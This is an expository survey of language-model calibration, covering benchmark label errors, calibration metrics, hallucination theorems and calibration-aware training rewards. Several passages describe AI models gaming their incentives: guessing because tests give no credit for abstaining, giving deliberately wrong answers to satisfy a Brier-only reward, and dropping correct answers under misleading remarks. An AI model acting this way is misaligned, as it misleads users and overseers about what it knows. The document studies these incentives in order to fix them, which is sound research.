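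Mistakes in the reference answers can last for years because designers often build new tests from old ones and copy the errors along with the questions (Land and Bikel 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). Land and Bikel look for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones, since this may mean that the reference answer is mistaken. Of the questions they flagged this way, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others.

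*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised the models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. If a model's average confidence had matched its true accuracy, the old labels would have made it look overconfident by the same amount.

### Disputed questions and long answers

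Labels are harder to assign when people disagree about the answer. Which river is longest depends partly on where one starts measuring, so a grader who accepts only "the Nile" may mark down a defensible answer. Land and Bikel also found questions like this, for which no single reference answer was defensible. In other cases, nobody can label a model's answer because nobody knows the truth. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is either true or false, but nobody knows which.

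Test designers can rewrite such questions or leave them out. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a test of expert-level academic questions, keeps its disputed questions in a separate set. Setting these aside makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but a model that is well calibrated on the settled questions that are left may be badly calibrated on disputed ones.

When experts disagree, designers can also score a model's confidence against the share of experts who accept its answer. If seven in ten geographers would accept "the Nile", a confidence of 0.7 in that answer would be a perfect match. But this wouldn't test whether the model's confidence matches how often such answers are true. Experts can agree on something false, so a model could score well by reproducing their mistakes.

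Researchers must also decide how to score refusals, such as "I don't know," which are neither right answers nor false ones. Feng and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. When they counted the 32 refusals in their second set of questions as failures, the advantage of the stated figures rose to 0.051 and was no longer easy to attribute to chance.

Before testing calibration on long answers, researchers must decide whether the confidence applies to each claim or to the whole answer. Suppose a model writes short biographies of ten claims each, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true. If one false claim makes a biography wrong, about 35% of the biographies will be right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A stated confidence of 0.9 would be well calibrated for each claim but far too high for the whole biography.

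Checking each claim separately seems better, but claims can be counted in different ways. "Obama was born in Honolulu in 1961" could be one claim or two. Adding easy claims, such as that Obama is a person, also raises a model's share of correct claims even though it knows nothing more about him. A grader could instead mark each biography out of ten. We could then compare a model's confidence with its average mark, but its confidence would have to be an estimate of the mark, not a probability that the answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard open-ended answers like these as an unsolved problem because neither confidence nor correctness has an agreed definition for them.

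### What each figure rewards

The choice of figure therefore determines what counts as good confidence. The share correct doesn't depend on confidence, so models A and B score the same on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent models or model families and found results on dozens of tests in each, but no calibration results in any. A researcher who reports only the share correct is measuring how often a model gives true answers, regardless of whether it is just as confident in its false ones.

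If she reports only the calibration error, A scores better than B. This makes sense if she wants to know whether people can take a model's figures at face value, because 70% of the answers to which A gives 70% confidence are right. But A's confidence wouldn't help a user decide which of its answers to check. *CALIBER* therefore also reports how often a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. By that measure, A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and B scores a perfect 1.

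B also does better on the Brier score, because the score measures what Joyce calls accuracy. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) shows that the score is 0 only if the confidence equals the truth value every time, apart from exceptions of negligible frequency. This standard is the closest these tests come to a truth norm for confidence, although a model can fall short of it by degrees. But it doesn't require the answers to be true. A model that gave ten false answers with a confidence of 0 in each would have a perfect Brier score.

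## Experiments in which calibration and correct answers come apart

Models A and B were invented, but tests of real language models also find that some are well calibrated even though they are often wrong, and that some training makes calibration worse while producing more right answers.

### Calibration that nobody trained for

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies *base models*, which have gone through only the first phase of training, next-token prediction. It examines whether these models' answers to questions are calibrated even though nobody trained them to be.

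For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They treated the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. When base models answered directly, in a few words or a sentence, they were well calibrated in nearly every test. The share of questions a model answered correctly did not predict its calibration error, and even the smallest models were well calibrated.

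Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its answers agree. Shifting some probability away from its most common answer on those questions would lower its average penalty in training. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They then assume that training makes such improvements when they are easy for the model to learn.

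Whether they are easy depends on what information the model has before it starts to answer. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to change the probabilities for its first token to make answers that name Paris less likely overall. It can do this only if its internal state already reflects how often it would end up naming Paris, but it doesn't need information about whether Paris is right.

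The researchers tested this explanation by training small additions to Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's own final answers. Models whose answers were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated. This result supports the explanation, but only the link between calibration and the training penalty has been fully proved.

If the explanation is right, later training can undo the calibration, because it often rewards preferred responses instead of accurate predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were both fairly well calibrated. A third, also trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was much less well calibrated. OpenAI similarly reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement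 learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and less so afterwards.

Calibration can also fail when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, even if its answers improve, because its initial state may not reflect where the reasoning will lead. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often only modestly more common than the others. If 60% of the answers to each problem agree and the most common answer is right every time, the calibration error is 0.4.

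These results apply to the share of agreeing answers, not to the confidence a model states, and few users will ask a question 50 times to find that share. The results also depend on the test questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory allows models to be miscalibrated on common misconceptions, such as the claim that the colour red angers bulls.

### Predicting success before trying

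Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks they had not yet attempted, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the researchers found no such trend for Llama or GPT. In general, models that solved more tasks were not better at predicting which ones they would solve.

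They also tested whether models would learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row and could see the results of its earlier attempts. If it accepted an offer, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one that predicted its successes perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

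All the models kept predicting that they would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated confidence only a little, but it came to accept about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned about nothing. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices made sense given their stated confidence and some dislike of risk. The main problem was overconfidence. This is some evidence that stated confidence reflects something that also guides a model's behaviour, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief.

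In a further experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and stated their chance of success after each step. As the models learned more about a task, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others. Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from faulty labels, if the tests rejected code that worked.

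For the short tasks, the researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would. They also had no human results for comparison. Their newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for models released in 2026. Developers could publish calibration results for newer models, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports they examined.

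### Confidence and evidence

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. If confidence is measured by how often the model's answers agree, its confidence was 1 on every question, so the selection guaranteed that it was perfectly calibrated on them. The researchers then added misleading text to each question, and the share of correct answers fell to 33.8%.

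In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When it read that several other speakers agreed on Jacob Palis, it changed its answer.

The researchers thought that an answer might be more stable if the model also got related questions right, such as questions about the rest of Viana's career. They wrote roughly eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. To calculate a score, they multiplied the share of correct answers on the original question by the geometric mean of the shares on the related ones. If a model is always right on the original question, 90% of the time on one related question and 40% of the time on another, its score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

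Four models were tested on facts that each model had always got right at first. After misleading remarks from other speakers, the share of correct answers fell by 11% to 19% for the facts with the highest scores and by 23% to 29% for those with the lowest. Two true answers can therefore have the same perfect confidence even though one is much easier to change with misleading remarks.

Changing an answer when other people disagree isn't always a fault, since their disagreement is evidence. The study also began only with right answers, so it doesn't show whether models would defend false answers just as firmly. But a model's perfect confidence in an isolated fact may be well calibrated without being justified, as Halim's confidence in sunshine could be.

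In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) varied the evidence that came with a question and recorded the stated confidence of 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The table shows some of their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Questions | Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Share correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | None | 0.85 | 67% | 0.18 |
| Science | Good evidence for the right answer | 0.94 | 84% | 0.11 |
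| Trivia | None | 0.83 | 85% | 0.04 |
| Trivia | Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.82 | 97% | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | None | 0.74 | 8% | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | False evidence | 0.93 | 2% | 0.91 |

Good evidence on the science questions improved both the answers and the calibration. On the trivia questions, a passage that reached the right answer by luck made the model correct more often but no more confident, so its calibration got worse. On the mathematics questions, false evidence made the model more confident and even less likely to be right. Irrelevant evidence on the science questions lowered confidence to 0.71 and the share correct to 53%, though it should have made no difference.

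Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same right answers, such as an authoritative source versus an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment versus a casual observation. Stronger evidence made both models more confident, but it did not always make them more accurate or better calibrated.

The models may still have responded well to their evidence. Even the anonymous posts in this comparison contained the right answer, but outside the test such posts are presumably wrong more often than authoritative sources, so it is reasonable to trust them less. A model that did so could be underconfident on these particular questions. The GPT-4o results also come from only 200 questions in each set, and both models are now old.

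### Calibrated probabilities that contradict each other

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still assign inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of 20 claims, ten of which are true. It then assigns 0.8 to ten of their negations, eight of which are true, and 0.2 to the other ten, two of which are true. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated for the claims, for the negations, and for all 40 statements together. But the probabilities of each claim and its negation sum to 1.3 or 0.7 instead of 1.

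An argument that Joyce takes from de Finetti implies that other probabilities would be more accurate for each pair, whichever statement was true. Researchers can test for this defect without labels showing which statements are true.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran such a test in September 2026 on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 160 passages, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should have summed to 1.

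| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with both figures on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 7% |
| Qwen, probability of "yes" as the next token | 0.293 | 42% |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 12% |

When the researchers used Qwen's token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Someone who acted on these figures might do opposite things depending on how she phrased the question. Jev did better, but the probabilities it gave to the three labels summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Its answers varied slightly when the researchers repeated a question, but its violations were about five times what this variation would explain.

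Some of the labels were themselves negative, so asking whether a passage was "not contradiction" involved a double negative. Jev still did much better than Qwen's token probabilities when Li and colleagues left these labels out. But they tested only two systems and turned off Qwen's reasoning. They also mention another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation almost always summed to 1, so the problem varies a good deal between models.

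Consistency does not guarantee calibration or truth either. A model that gave every falsehood a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0 would pass this test.

### Why a calibrated text model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a theorem that seems to tie calibration to *falsehood*. To "hallucinate" is to produce a plausible false statement. The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from a general rule. It makes several simplifying assumptions:

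- The training documents are independent samples from an unchanging body of text.
- Each document states at most one such fact, and everything it states is true.
- The model writes without a question or other prompt.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- The statements missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true.

Suppose that half of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once. We can estimate, using a method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, that about half of future reports will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give a total probability of about one half to reports it has not seen. Almost all of these are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so about half of the reports it writes will be false.

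More generally, Kalai and Vempala show that for at least 99% of possible training sets,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − corrections.

The corrections are small if the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result and specifies that a perfectly calibrated model is certain to produce falsehoods only if the share of facts missing from its training data is larger than the error term.

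A model could avoid false statements by repeating only reports it had seen. But it would be badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it would give no probability to new reports, which make up half of future ones. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that appear many times in the training data.

Their notion of calibration compares the probability that a model *produces* a statement with how often that statement occurs in the kind of text the model learned from. Ordinary tests instead measure how often confident answers are true.

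A model can be calibrated in both senses while producing mostly falsehoods. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it picks a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, but if it also outputs a confidence of 1/365, that confidence will be perfectly calibrated. The theorem implies that such a model will produce false statements, but not that it will assign them high confidence.

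*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The calibration condition is even weaker here. The researchers take all the responses that the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training data. A model that gave every possible response the same probability would pass this check without having learned anything.

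The extended result still allows for a system that makes no false statements. Such a system can answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else, but its output won't match the frequencies in ordinary text.

### Tests that reward guessing

According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, later training could remove many of these false statements, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model scores best by always guessing, even when its guess is almost certainly wrong.

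The paper proposes that each question should include a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn none, but a wrong answer would lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so a model with a 0.7 chance of being right can expect 0.4 points from answering and should answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so the same model can expect −0.2 points from answering and should say "I don't know". (The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at the 0.75 threshold as two points, which does not fit its formula.)

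Models A and B got the same seven of ten questions right, but this rule gives them different scores. A's confidence is always 0.7, so it answers every question with a threshold of 0.5 and scores 7 − 3 = 4, but answers none with a threshold of 0.75 and scores 0. B's confidence is 0.9 in its right answers and 0.1 in its wrong ones, so it gives only the right answers with either threshold and scores 7. Unlike the calibration error, this score rewards B for separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

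The paper's term for following the rule at every threshold is *behavioural calibration*. It concerns when a model answers, not what number it states, so researchers can test it by counting right and wrong answers at different thresholds. It does not require every answer to be true. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at a threshold of 0.9, with a 95% chance of being right about each. On average, it would gain 95 points for right answers and lose 45 for the five wrong ones, scoring 50 overall. Saying "I don't know" to all 100 would score zero.

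This is a proposal, not an experiment, and the paper leaves open whether existing models would follow such instructions. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike, although some errors do far more harm than others.

### A reward for right answers and for calibration

Developers can build a similar incentive into training. Models that reason before answering often learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which takes no account of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

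reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)².

Correctness is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The reward has two parts because a Brier penalty alone could encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with a confidence of 0.7, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0, it avoids any penalty and is perfectly calibrated, but the answer is useless. Damani and colleagues raise this worry about earlier methods that trained models for calibration alone.

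With both parts, a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right does best to state a confidence of *p*. Its expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This expected reward rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the example, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.49, and the deliberately wrong one has 0.

The logarithmic penalty is also strictly proper, but it would not work in the same way. If the best answer had only a 0.5 chance of being right, the expected penalty would be about 0.69, more than the expected reward of 0.5 for correctness, so the model would again do better with an answer it could be sure was wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with the Brier score, and that a similar reward is possible with any strictly proper penalty with an upper limit.

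The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters. They trained one version on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs, and another on mathematics problems. They then compared the new reward with the usual one, which depends only on whether the answer is right.

| Test questions | Reward | Share correct | Calibration error |
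|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | Usual | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Combining facts | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Usual | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The models gave almost the same share of right answers under both rewards, but their calibration was very different. On the factual questions, the model with the usual reward had a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37 each, as would a model that claimed to be certain of every answer and was right 63% of the time.

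The Brier penalty reduced the Brier score on these questions from 0.37 to 0.21. But a model with the same share correct could have scored about 0.24 by stating 62% confidence every time. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence to a suitable overall level, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones.

The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the model trained with the usual reward to reason this way, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed this reasoning from the model trained with the new reward, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

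Better calibration also helped the researchers choose answers. When they drew several answers to a question and gave more weight to those with higher stated confidence, they got more right answers than by simple majority vote.

The benefits were smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the model that had learned to combine facts had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the usual reward. On some of these questions, it also gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right, so its probabilities summed to more than 1.

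The reward also depends on the labels used in training. For factual questions, the researchers labeled answers by exact match, so the model was trained to estimate the probability that its answer matched the reference, which can be lower than the probability that the answer is true.
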